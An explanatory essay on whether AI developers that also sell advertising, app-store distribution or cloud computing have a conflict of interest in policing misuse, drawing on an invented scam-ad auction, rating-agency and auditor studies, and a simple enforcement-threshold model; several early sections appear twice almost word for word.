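# Conflicts of interest when AI developers also profit from downstream misuse

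## The companies that build AI models and also sell advertising, apps and computing

Most of the large companies that train AI models also sell other products and services. Google and Meta sell advertising, Apple and Google run app stores, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and nearly all of them offer subscriptions. These businesses earn revenue from fraudsters in the same way as from honest customers. The companies also write their own rules against fraud and decide how strictly to enforce them. Whether this arrangement makes them enforce the rules less is an empirical question, but examining it properly requires a few definitions and an account of which company owns which businesses.

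Misuse, here, means using an AI model or service to do something that the law or the company's own published policy forbids. Fraud qualifies, and so does making sexual images of real people without their consent. The reference to company policy matters because companies forbid a good deal that no law does, and they change their minds. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned customers from using Claude to build networks of fake websites that sway search engines and AI answers. The same revision dropped a blanket ban on using Claude to target voters with personalized messages, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. No legislature had to act for either change. (It follows that a company can reduce its misuse, on paper, by editing a web page.)

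A developer is a company that trains AI models, whatever else it sells. A layer is a business that stands between a model and the public: advertising, distribution (app stores, subscriptions, social platforms) or cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). Economists use "vertical integration" for one company's ownership of successive stages of production. Here it means owning a model and at least one layer that earns money from the model's use. By this definition, almost every developer is integrated to some degree, because almost all of them sell subscriptions. Developers differ in how many layers they own and how much of their income each layer brings in.

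### How each layer earns money

Advertising pays for services that users get free. Each time somebody opens a page or an app, the ad system takes a fraction of a second to run an auction among the ads eligible to appear there. Advertisers may pay per thousand views, per click, or per result, such as a sale. Where they pay per click, the platform earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, so it typically ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, with some adjustment for quality. In many of these auctions, the winner pays only what it takes to beat the runner-up. Prices can change quickly. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that ChatGPT's price per thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks in 2026.

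App stores take a commission on app sales and on digital purchases inside apps. Apple and Google have usually charged 15 to 30%, though courts and regulators have made cheaper options available in some countries. The commission on a $30 monthly subscription bought through the store is $4.50 to $9 at those rates. A free app with no digital purchases generates no commission.

Heavier misuse brings a company more revenue when it charges by use, but not when it charges a flat subscription fee. Cloud customers pay by the hour for a chip or by the million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. Someone who uses ten times as many tokens to run a fraud therefore pays ten times as much. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so a heavy user takes up more of the company's computing power without paying more.

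### One fraudulent ad, from the writing tool to the auction

Suppose a fraudster wants to sell shares in an investment fund that does not exist. (The fund, the fraudster and every figure in this example are invented.)

The ad needs text and a picture, perhaps of a contented retired couple. A general chatbot on a $20 monthly subscription will produce both unless it refuses, and its developer keeps the $20. Advertising platforms also offer writing tools. Meta's Advantage+ creative generates alternative texts and images for an ad in a few clicks, according to *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law*, a lawsuit against Meta by the County of Santa Clara in California. A platform can afford to give such a tool away because it charges for running the ad.

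The fraudster now opens an advertising account, uploads the ad, picks an audience and names a price. At this point the platform has its chance to reject the ad. If it doesn't, the ad enters auctions against whatever else is on offer, for instance these two rivals:

| Bidder | Bid per click | Predicted clicks per 1,000 views | Value of bid per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake fund | $2.00 | 30 | $60 |
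| Shoe shop | $1.50 | 20 | $30 |
| Bank | $2.50 | 10 | $25 |

The fake fund wins. To match the shoe shop's $30 it has to pay $1.00 for each of its 30 clicks, so the platform collects $30 per thousand views. After 10,000 clicks the fraudster has paid the platform $10,000. The people who clicked landed on a website that runs on rented servers, for which the fraudster has paid a cloud company perhaps $50. If one visitor in 500 then sends $2,000 by bank transfer, the fraud takes in $40,000, and no layer receives a share of that. (Had the fraudster sold a paid app instead, the app store would have taken its commission.)

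A company that sells only the chatbot earns $20 from this fraud, while one that also owns the ad auction earns $10,020. The second company also has two chances to stop the ad, when its model writes the text and when its auction receives it.

But $10,000 overstates what the platform would lose by banning the fake fund. Without the fund, the shoe shop would win the spot and pay enough to match the bank's bid, so the platform would earn $25 per thousand views instead of $30. Over the whole campaign, the ban would cost the platform about $1,700. The loss is this small because I assumed that two honest advertisers bid close behind the fund. Where few legitimate advertisers want the spot, a ban would cost more. Santa Clara County complains of the same displacement, saying that scam ads push out legitimate ones.

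## The companies that build AI models and also sell advertising, apps and computing

Most of the large companies that train AI models also sell other products and services. Google and Meta sell advertising, Apple and Google run app stores, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and nearly all of them offer subscriptions. These businesses earn money from fraudsters in the same way as from honest customers. They also write the rules against fraud and decide how strictly to enforce them. We need evidence to tell whether this arrangement makes them enforce the rules less, and framing the question properly requires a few definitions and an account of which company owns which business.

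Misuse, here, means using an AI model or service to do something that the law or the company's own published policy forbids. Fraud qualifies, and so does making sexual images of real people without their consent. The reference to company policy matters because companies forbid a good deal that no law does, and they change their minds. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned customers from using Claude to build networks of fake websites that sway search engines and AI answers. The same revision dropped a blanket ban on using Claude to target voters with personalized messages, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. No legislature had to act for either change. (It follows that a company can reduce its misuse, on paper, by editing a web page.)

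A developer is a company that trains AI models, whatever else it sells. A layer is one of three kinds of business between a model and the public: advertising, distribution (app stores, subscriptions, social platforms) or cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). Economists call a company "vertically integrated" when it owns successive stages of production. Here, the term means that a company owns a model and at least one layer that earns money from the model's use. Almost every developer is integrated to some degree, since almost all of them sell subscriptions. Developers differ in how many layers they own and how much of their income each layer brings in.

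### How each layer earns money

Advertising pays for services that users get free. Each time someone opens a page or an app, the ad system runs a split-second auction among the ads eligible to appear there. Advertisers may pay per thousand views, per click, or per result, such as a sale. Prices can move quickly. ChatGPT's price per thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*). When advertisers pay per click, the platform earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, so it typically ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, with some adjustment for quality. In many of these auctions, the winner pays only the amount needed to beat the runner-up.

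App stores take a commission on app sales and on digital purchases inside apps. Apple and Google have usually charged 15 to 30%, or $4.50 to $9 on a $30 monthly subscription bought through the store, though courts and regulators have made cheaper options available in some countries. A free app that sells nothing yields no commission.

Cloud customers pay by use, either per hour for a chip or per million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text), so someone who uses a model ten times as much for fraud pays ten times as much. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so heavier misuse takes up more of the company's computing power without bringing in more revenue.

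### One fraudulent ad, from the writing tool to the auction

Suppose a fraudster wants to sell shares in an investment fund that does not exist. (The fund, the fraudster and every figure in this example are invented.)

The ad needs a text and a picture, perhaps of a happy retired couple. A general chatbot with a $20 monthly subscription will produce both unless it refuses, and its developer keeps the $20. Advertising platforms also offer their own writing tools. Meta's tool, Advantage+ creative, generates alternative texts and images for an ad in a few clicks, according to the *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* that the County of Santa Clara, California, filed against Meta. A platform can give such a tool away because it earns its money from selling ad space.

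The fraudster now opens an advertising account, uploads the ad, picks an audience and names a price. At this point the platform has its chance to reject the ad. If it doesn't, the ad enters auctions against whatever else is on offer, for instance these two rivals:

| Bidder | Bid per click | Predicted clicks per 1,000 views | Value of bid per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake fund | $2.00 | 30 | $60 |
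| Shoe shop | $1.50 | 20 | $30 |
| Bank | $2.50 | 10 | $25 |

The fake fund wins. To match the shoe shop's $30 it has to pay $1.00 for each of its 30 clicks, so the platform collects $30 per thousand views. After 10,000 clicks the fraudster has paid the platform $10,000. The people who clicked landed on a website that runs on rented servers, for which the fraudster has paid a cloud company perhaps $50. If one visitor in 500 then sends $2,000 by bank transfer, the fraud takes in $40,000, and no layer receives a share of that. (Had the fraudster sold a paid app instead, the app store would have taken its commission.)

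A company that sells only the chatbot earns $20 from this fraud, while one that also owns the ad auction earns $10,020. The second company also has two chances to stop the ad, first when its model writes the text and again when its auction receives it.

But the platform would lose less than $10,000 by banning the fake fund. The shoe shop would then win the spot and pay enough to match the bank, bringing in $25 per thousand views instead of $30. Over the whole campaign, the ban would cost the platform about $1,700. The loss is this small only because two honest bidders are close behind the fund. Where few legitimate advertisers want the spot, banning the fraudster costs more. Santa Clara County describes the same displacement when it complains that scam ads push out legitimate ones.

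### Who owns what in late 2026

| Company | Its AI | Advertising (share of revenue) | Distribution | Computing or model access billed by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Meta AI | About 98% | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Marginal in 2025 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Gemini | About three quarters | Search, YouTube, Google Play | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft | MAI models, Copilot | About 5%, from search and news alone | Windows, Bing, LinkedIn | Azure |
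| Amazon | Nova, Ergo | Roughly a tenth | Online store, Fire devices | Amazon Web Services |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence | App Store ads; no separate figure | App Store, iPhone | None |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI and X) | Grok | Ads on X | X, Grok subscriptions | Grok access, data centers |
| OpenAI | GPT models, ChatGPT | About 4 to 6% | ChatGPT subscriptions | Model access |
| Anthropic | Claude | None | Claude subscriptions | Model access |

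Meta depends on advertising more than any other company in the table. It reported about $201 billion of revenue for 2025, over $196 billion of it from ads. Meta (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $60.8 billion, up 28% from a year earlier, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that AI was "accelerating our core business". Santa Clara County alleges that Meta earns about $7 billion a year from scam ads.

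Google's advertising business is larger, at $265 billion a year according to Fortune (2026), but Google also has more business outside advertising. It places ads in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. As of January 2026, it had kept ads out of the Gemini chatbot app.

At Amazon and Microsoft, the main business to watch is cloud computing. Amazon has just released Ergo, its first open model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Outsiders can download an open model and run it on any computers they like, including ones they rent from Amazon.

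SpaceX, the rocket company, also owns xAI, which develops Grok, and the social platform X, where people use Grok and advertisers buy space. It also rents out data centers, including to Anthropic, a competitor. Under a contract that SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to the investment site inter.capital. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

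### OpenAI sells advertising and Anthropic refuses to

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort". On February 9, 2026, the company began showing ads below ChatGPT's replies to American users of the free version and of Go, a cheap subscription, but not to users on more expensive plans, according to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort* (2026). Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model infers what the user wants from the conversation, and an auction then determines which ad appears.

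OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated August 31, put the company's fast-growing advertising business at $1 billion in annualized revenue, with tens of thousands of advertisers. Since May, small firms had been able to buy ads through a self-service system, without an OpenAI salesperson. Self-service helps an ad business grow, but it also means the platform sells to customers its staff have never met.

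OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave newer figures in early December, saying that annualized ad revenue had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualized figure projects a short period over twelve months, so a shopping holiday inflates it. Ads supply between 4 and 6% of total annualized revenue, based on the total of roughly $50 billion that Forlini cites.

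OpenAI has told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The 2026 target looks out of reach. Even if each announced annual rate had applied throughout the period leading up to its announcement, and the $3 billion rate lasts through December, ad revenue for the year would be about $1.3 billion. Still, a company that expects $100 billion from advertisers has reason to care about them well before the money arrives.

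OpenAI promises that it labels ads clearly, that advertisers do not see private conversations, and that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ad selection runs separately from the system that writes the replies. These measures address the concern about slanted advice, but they do not address how readily OpenAI will turn away a paying advertiser who may be a fraud.

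Anthropic, by contrast, committed in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) to keeping Claude free of ads, including ads shown beside the conversation. It gave the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would explore stress, habits and so on, while one funded by ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argued that ads reward a company for the time people spend with a product, even though the most useful exchange may be short, and that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" once revenue targets depend on them.

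Anthropic's promise not to run ads also promotes its own product, and the company says only that it will be open about its reasons if it has to reconsider. Its accounts so far are consistent with the promise. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the October 2026 filing lists no advertising product, and that the revenue, for the first half of the year, came from metered use and subscriptions. Anthropic still ruled out ads after it sold shares to the public, though Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that its heavy financial commitments could test the policy. Even without ads, Anthropic can earn money from misuse, because a fraudster on a metered account pays for every token until the company closes the account.

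### Whose model, and whose revenue

A company can profit from misuse of its own model. If Meta's ad-writing tool drafts an ad for a fake fund and Meta's auction sells the space, Meta both supplies the tool and collects the ad revenue. xAI is in a similar position when a paying subscriber uses Grok to make forbidden images. In both cases, the company can act on the model itself, by training it to refuse or by checking what it produces.

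A company can also profit when somebody misuses a model that another developer built. If the fake fund made its ad with a downloaded Chinese model and ran it through Google's auction, Google would collect the same $10,000 even if Gemini refused all requests from fraudsters. Cloud companies are often in this position. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms, as Sacra notes, and Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic. A company that earns money this way cannot retrain the model, but it can remove the ad, the app or the customer, losing some revenue each time.

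Much of the evidence on revenue from misuse does not distinguish between misuse of the company's own AI, misuse of another company's AI, and misuse that involves no AI. Ads carry no reliable mark showing whether a model wrote them, or which one. A platform's income from fraudulent ads is therefore little evidence of how well the company guards its own AI.

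## What counts as a conflict of interest

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about how to define a conflict of interest since at least the early 1980s, mostly with doctors, lawyers, engineers and accountants in mind. They agree that a judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has a conflict of interest and should hand the case to somebody else. An AI developer that sells advertising and also decides which ads are fraudulent is a harder case, because it isn't obvious that the developer owes anyone a fair decision.

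### Thompson's definition, Davis's definition and their critics

In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), written for doctors, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to protect, such as a patient's health, and the secondary interest is usually money. Thompson considers it legitimate to want money, as long as that doesn't outweigh the patient's health.

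*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, by a committee of the US National Academies, builds on Thompson's work and stresses that a conflict lies in the situation, whether or not anyone gives in to temptation. A doctor who insists that a drug company's money never changed a prescription may be right, but still has a conflict. The committee also had practical reasons for not judging motives. Outsiders can rarely establish why somebody made a decision, the influence may be unconscious, and the harm may already have happened by the time anyone can tell that the decision was bad. These problems are worse for an advertising platform, which makes far more decisions than any doctor and shows outsiders almost none of them.

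The philosopher Michael Davis put judgment at the center. On the account he first published in 1982, a person has a conflict of interest if a relationship requires that person to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf, and a special interest tends to interfere with that judgment. Davis, in *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, works through the case of an engineer who is invited to join a committee that hands out research grants while applying for one of the grants. The engineer might mark down rival proposals. Or the engineer might try so hard to be fair that the rivals get off too lightly. So a conflict makes judgment less reliable without telling us which way it will err. (Anyone who wants to show that AI companies err towards leniency therefore needs more than the existence of a conflict.)

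Critics of Davis object that some conflicts do not affect judgment. Thomas Carson, in *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004), argued that money can tempt people to violate their official duties even when they know exactly what those duties are. Suppose a law gives a platform two days to delete an image after a complaint. The platform has little to judge, but it may still be tempted to miss the deadline. Carson expected Davis to call such a case disloyalty, and replied that a conflict of interest causes the disloyalty. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, kept Davis's focus on judgment but widened the definition to cover threats to good judgment in the broadest terms.

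The law professor Marc Rodwin sees the opposite problem in Thompson's definition, which he considers too loose. In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, he holds that the law has long had a clear concept. A conflict of interest exists when someone has an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also has an incentive or a competing loyalty that encourages them to breach that obligation. Google's ad exchange is an example of competing loyalties, since Google has acted for both buyers and sellers of advertising. Rodwin fears that as definitions move away from legal usage, every possible source of bias will count as a conflict of interest, including a scientist's fondness for a theory.

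*Subconscious value influences on science* raises a different complaint, that Thompson used the word "interest" without separating what somebody actually wants from what is worth wanting. The ambiguity does little harm for doctors, because most of them do want their patients to get better. It matters more for a company, which ought to want to protect its users from fraud. We are trying to find out how much it actually wants to when fraud is profitable.

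### Externalities, negligence, corruption and the profit motive

In the earlier example of the invented investment fund that advertised for victims, the victims' loss is an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people outside a deal. The deal here is between the platform and the fraudster. A factory that pollutes a river also creates an externality, but it doesn't have a conflict of interest in this sense, because nobody has asked it to judge whether the river is clean.

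If the platform let the ad through because its reviewers lacked the skill or care to spot it, that was a failure of competence, and perhaps negligence in law. Davis distinguishes this from a failure of independence, in which competent people do the job worse because of some pressure or loyalty. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because a badly designed fraud filter and a deliberately lenient one can let through the same ads.

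A reviewer who accepts $500 from a fraudster to approve an ad is corrupt. Davis held that accepting a bribe is more serious than having a conflict of interest, because it is at least disloyal and sometimes a crime. But the offer of a bribe can create a conflict of interest while the reviewer is still considering it.

Finally, the platform has an ordinary profit motive to sell as many ads as it can. This becomes a conflict of interest only when the platform also has a duty and the profit may distort how it carries out that duty.

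Whether a problem is called an externality or a conflict of interest matters because the usual remedies differ. Economists usually propose a tax or a fine for an externality. A conflict of interest is usually handled by disclosing it, taking the decision away from the conflicted party, or making that party give up the interest.

### Does a company owe the public a fair judgment?

A skeptic can object that AI companies have no conflict of interest. A platform never agreed to judge ads on the public's behalf. Its reviewers work for the platform, so if they approve a profitable ad, they are arguably doing their job well. On this view, the platform has a profit motive and its victims bear an externality, and calling this a conflict of interest only adds indignation.

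A respectable theory of the corporation supports the skeptic. In *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, the law professor Einer Elhauge describes what he calls the canonical view in law and economics, that managers should maximize profit because the law can deal with whatever harm a business does. Elhauge disagrees and argues that American law already gives managers considerable discretion to sacrifice profits for the public good. Other countries go further. *Competing visions of the corporation and fiduciary obligation* (2026) contrasts the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, with British and Australian law, which preserves a broader idea of a company's social role.

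But none of this answers the skeptic, because managers who are allowed to give up profit to stop fraud are not required to. A company has a conflict of interest in Davis's or Rodwin's sense only if it owes somebody a duty to decide properly.

Rodwin notes that rules on conflicts of interest first applied to fiduciaries, people the law entrusts with someone else's affairs, and later spread to anyone with a legal duty to serve a particular party or perform a particular role. A company might acquire such a duty through its published policies, its contracts or a statute.

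Published policies give the weakest legal support. A company that announces it removes scam ads encourages people to trust the ads it does show, so it seems fair to hold it to the role it has claimed, but that is a moral argument. The more obvious legal wrong is misleading people about what the company does. Santa Clara County sued Meta on that basis, under a false advertising law, but a company can avoid that charge by promising less.

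A platform's contract terms typically allow it to remove bad ads but don't require it to, and courts have disagreed about whether such terms bind the platform. The terms also protect only the people who agreed to them. Nudify apps, for example, use AI to make sexual or undressed images of real people without their consent. If a stranger runs a woman's photograph through one, she may have no contract with the app, the app store or the developer of the model.

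A statute can create a duty of impartial judgment. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes close to doing so by requiring online services to enforce their own terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". Under that requirement, a platform that earns money from the ads it must judge has a conflict of interest on any of the definitions above. The Act governs services that carry other people's content, so it fits an ad system or an app store better than a model's refusals. American federal law has no general equivalent.

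The skeptic is partly right. An American developer whose enforcement rests only on its own published policy has a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, if one accepts that protecting people from misuse is its primary interest, but probably not in Rodwin's. The term is still useful if defined slightly more loosely. In this looser sense, a company has a conflict of interest when it has publicly committed, or is legally required, to decide what counts as misuse and earns money from some of the things it must decide about. Readers who find this definition too broad can substitute "incentive", since the question of whether the money changes the company's decisions stays the same.

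### Rating agencies that sell consulting

Economists have measured how money changes decisions in other industries. Investors rely on credit-rating agencies to grade bonds, but the companies that issue the bonds pay for the grades. Many agencies also sell consulting to the same companies, which makes them a fairly close parallel to an AI developer that polices its customers and has a second business that profits from them.

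In 2010 India's securities regulator ordered rating agencies to disclose how much of their income from each issuer came from services other than ratings. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used the disclosures to study 7,083 firms between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 bought consulting at some point. Strong firms buy more consulting, so a simple comparison of ratings exaggerates the bias. About 31% of AAA ratings came with a consulting contract, against less than 1% of ratings below investment grade. After allowing for industry, consulting clients had ratings about three notches higher than other firms (one notch is the step from AA to AA-).

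Baghai and Becker compared ratings of the same firm in the same year. If two agencies rated a firm and only one of them sold it consulting, the firm's quality could not explain why they disagreed. The consulting agency rated the firm about 0.3 notches higher on average, a tenth of the unadjusted gap. The effect was larger where a better grade was worth more. For example, Indian mutual funds can only buy bonds rated BBB- or higher. Among firms with split ratings and at least one rating just below such a threshold, the gap was about one notch, though Baghai and Becker urge caution about that figure because they selected the firms by their ratings.

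Baghai and Becker found that rating agencies' consulting clients defaulted more often than other firms with the same rating, and that the excess grew with the fees the clients paid. If the agencies had simply learned through consulting how sound these clients were, the clients should have defaulted no more often than the other firms. The study is persuasive because it checks the agencies' judgment against later defaults. It also found bias even though the industry already kept its consultants in separate subsidiaries, behind internal firewalls. Baghai and Becker found no evidence that anyone had bought a rating outright.

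Changing who pays has also had effects, though it is less clear what they mean. In July 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for ratings and began charging issuers, four years after its rival Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings before S&P switched, but S&P then caught up, raising its ratings by about a fifth of a category on average. The increase appeared only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. However, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that once agencies charged issuers, they became better at predicting default relative to agencies that investors paid. This suggests that the higher ratings were also better informed.

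Ownership can create a conflict of interest even without a fee from the customer. After Moody's sold shares to the public in 2000, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which those two shareholders had important stakes more favorably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size of the stake and how long the shareholder had held it.

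### Auditors who sell consulting

The evidence on auditors suggests the opposite, or at least does not support the same conclusion. An auditor who doubts that a client will survive the coming year must say so in a going-concern opinion. Clients hate these opinions because lenders and suppliers read them. An auditor who also sells the client consulting has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors who earned more from consulting issued fewer of these warnings. They found no significant association with consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. The result held when they looked at unexpectedly high fees and when they allowed for the possibility that fees and opinions influence each other. A plausible explanation is that investors sue auditors who stay silent before a collapse,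 and an auditor's signature is worth little once people stop trusting it. Congress nevertheless banned auditors that same year, after the Enron scandal, from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

In more recent work on Australian audits, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange did find that higher consulting fees went with fewer going-concern warnings. But the profession has long argued that consulting teaches auditors about their clients, and a well-informed auditor might issue fewer needless warnings, so the finding doesn't settle the matter.

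Together, these studies make it reasonable to expect some bias when a company polices its own customers, but not to assume that the bias will be large. They also suggest that the threat of a lost lawsuit or a ruined reputation can eliminate this bias.

### The argument in four premises

The case against developers that own other layers runs as follows:

1. The company earns money from misuse through a layer it owns.
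2. Stricter enforcement would cost the company more than it saves.
3. The people who set enforcement give weight to that money.
4. A developer that did not own the layer would enforce more strictly.

Therefore, owning the layer weakens enforcement.

The first three premises describe how money could weaken enforcement, and the fourth is that ownership is the reason. Any of the four could be false, and different evidence would refute each one.

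**Premise 1** fails if, according to its accounts, the company keeps little or nothing from misuse. An ad bought with a stolen card earns nothing once the bank reverses the charge, and heavy users on a flat subscription may cost more to serve than they pay.

**Premise 2** concerns the next step up in strictness from the company's current level of enforcement. If the company tightens enforcement, it loses some misuse revenue and some honest customers whom it blocks by mistake, and it spends more on checking. It also reduces its exposure, meaning its expected losses from misuse through fines, damages, lost customers and harm to its reputation. Misuse revenue counts here only if honest advertisers would not replace it, as with the invented fund. A company that tightened enforcement and ended up no poorer would be evidence against the premise. If premise 2 is generally false, a selfish company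 has good reason to tighten enforcement without being forced to.

**Premise 3** is about decisions inside the company. A revenue guardrail, meaning an internal limit on how much revenue enforcement may cost, would be direct evidence for it. The premise would be false if the people who set the rules never saw revenue figures, had no bonus that depended on them, and treated equally suspicious customers alike however much they spent. The Indian study suggests a good test, which is to compare ads that a platform's own systems rate as equally suspicious and see whether those from bigger spenders stay up longer. The test should also check how many of the ads turned out to be fraudulent, because otherwise the platform can reply that its big customers deserved the benefit of the doubt. Sincere denials from staff would not refute the premise, because the influence may be unconscious.

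**Premise 4** is the hardest to test because it compares a real company with one that doesn't exist. It concerns the model developer's incentives. If Meta sold its AI business, the advertising business it kept would have as much reason as before to take the fake fund's money. But a developer that earns only a subscription fee from a fraudster has less reason to tolerate the fraudster than one that also sells the ads. If the premise is right, a developer without the extra layer will refuse more, check more and close more accounts. The premise would be less plausible if developers with no advertising or app store turned out to be just as lax, or if companies enforced their rules as before when they bought or sold a layer. Any comparison has to allow for differences in skill, size and the law that applies, and for what a developer can no longer see once it has sold the ad system.

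The separate developer would also have interests of its own. Carson's essay quotes the philosopher Michael Bayles's point that doctors paid per treatment have a reason to treat too much, while salaried doctors have a reason to treat too little. Similarly, *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that rating agencies that charge investors lean towards the ratings those investors would like, though scrutiny by a rated company's other investors can counteract this. A developer that gave up advertising could still earn money from fraudsters, as Anthropic can. The fair comparison is with that developer, since AI developers want to be paid for their models.

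## How a company decides how much misuse to block

Premise 2 of the argument was that stricter enforcement would cost a company more than it saves. We would need evidence to know whether that is true of Google or Meta, but simple arithmetic shows what the answer depends on.

A company rarely knows for certain that an ad is fraudulent. Its software estimates the probability of fraud, and the company has to decide how high that probability must be before blocking the ad. This cutoff is the company's enforcement threshold.

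### The threshold for a single ad

The formula below is an illustration, and no company is known to use it. Suppose an ad has probability p of being fraudulent and earns the company r if it runs. If a fraudulent ad runs, it also costs the company L in fines, refunds, lost users and bad publicity. Blocking an honest advertiser costs the company g on top of the lost r, because the advertiser may take its future business elsewhere.

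If the company runs the ad, it can expect to make r − pL. If it blocks the ad, it earns nothing and can expect to lose (1 − p)g. Blocking is therefore the better choice when −(1 − p)g is greater than r − pL, which rearranges to:

p > (r + g) / (L + g)

| Revenue from the ad (r) | Extra cost of blocking an honest advertiser (g) | Cost of running a fraud (L) | Block when the probability of fraud exceeds |
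|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.05 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 20 | 2.1 | 95% |

When g is zero, the threshold is r divided by L. A company that loses ten times the ad's revenue on every fraud should block an ad when the chance of fraud reaches 10%. If L is smaller than r, the company should never block anything, even when it is certain of fraud, because each fraudulent ad brings in more revenue than the company loses on it.

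A competent, selfish company satisfies premise 2 almost automatically, because once it sets its threshold at the level the formula gives, any stricter threshold lowers its profit. It is therefore more useful to ask how far that threshold is from one that would suit the victims.

Victims of the invented investment fund lost $40,000, or $120 per thousand views of the ad, while banning the ad would have cost the platform $5 per thousand views. If g is zero, a platform that had to repay the victims in full would block such an ad once it saw about a 4% chance of fraud, but one that expected to lose only $6 per thousand views would wait until it was 83% sure.

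A developer that also owns another layer, such as the ad auction, gives up more revenue when it turns a fraudster away, so its r is higher. If L stays the same, its threshold rises. But L may rise too, since a company that runs the auction is easier to blame, and economists' models of AI supply chains differ on which effect is larger.

### Why a real threshold doesn't reveal the company's costs

Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher rates to suspects it was less certain about, according to Consumer Reports (2026), which was summarizing a Reuters investigation. This threshold doesn't establish that a fraud costs Meta only $1.05 for every dollar of revenue, as putting 95% into the formula would suggest.

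One reason is that g, the loss from wrongly banning an honest advertiser, could be large. If that loss is twenty times the revenue from one ad, a 95% threshold fits an L of about 2.1. If it is a hundred times the revenue, the threshold fits an L of 6.3. Losses of either size are plausible if the advertiser would have kept buying ads for years. A company may therefore set a strict standard of proof because it fears losing honest customers, rather than because it wants to keep dishonest ones.

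It is also easy to get r wrong. An outsider might use the $30 per thousand views that the fake fund pays, when the right figure is the $5 that the platform would lose by banning it. If L is $50, using $30 gives a threshold of 60%, while using $5 gives 10%.

L also varies from ad to ad. Most fraudulent ads probably cost the platform nothing, but an occasional one leads to a government investigation. The software's probabilities may also be wrong. Of the ads it scores at 95%, perhaps 80% are really fraudulent, or 99%. The company may also have picked 95% as its threshold simply because it is a round number.

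Finally, instead of simply running or blocking a suspicious ad, a real company can ask the advertiser for identification, show the ad to fewer people or charge more for it. Charging suspected fraudsters more makes fraud less attractive, but it also raises r on the ads the company most suspects, so banning those ads becomes more expensive.

### Selling to firms that harm users

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) presents the closest published model to the case of paid scam ads. In the model, users join a platform for free, and the platform charges firms for each contact with a user. Some firms are safe, while others are harmful, gaining more from each contact and doing more damage. The platform can spend money on screening, and the more it spends, the larger the share of harmful firms it detects and blocks.

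The most relevant case here is when the harmful firms are "judgment proof", so victims can't collect much from them because the firms have no money or have disappeared. Raising the price doesn't keep these firms out, since the safe firms would leave first, so the platform can only block them by screening. Hua and Spier show that the platform will screen only if it loses money on each harmful firm it keeps, which happens when the price per contact is lower than the damages the platform expects to pay per contact. For example, if a harmful firm pays $1 per contact and harms one user in ten, the platform screens only when it expects to pay more than $10 for each user harmed. If the law makes the platform pay nothing, it doesn't screen.

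This is the threshold formula's "never block" case, derived for a whole market instead of a single ad. It assumes that users join the platform and stay despite the harm. Hua and Spier also rule out charging detected firms a higher price, and remark that such surcharges would strengthen the platform's incentive to keep those firms.

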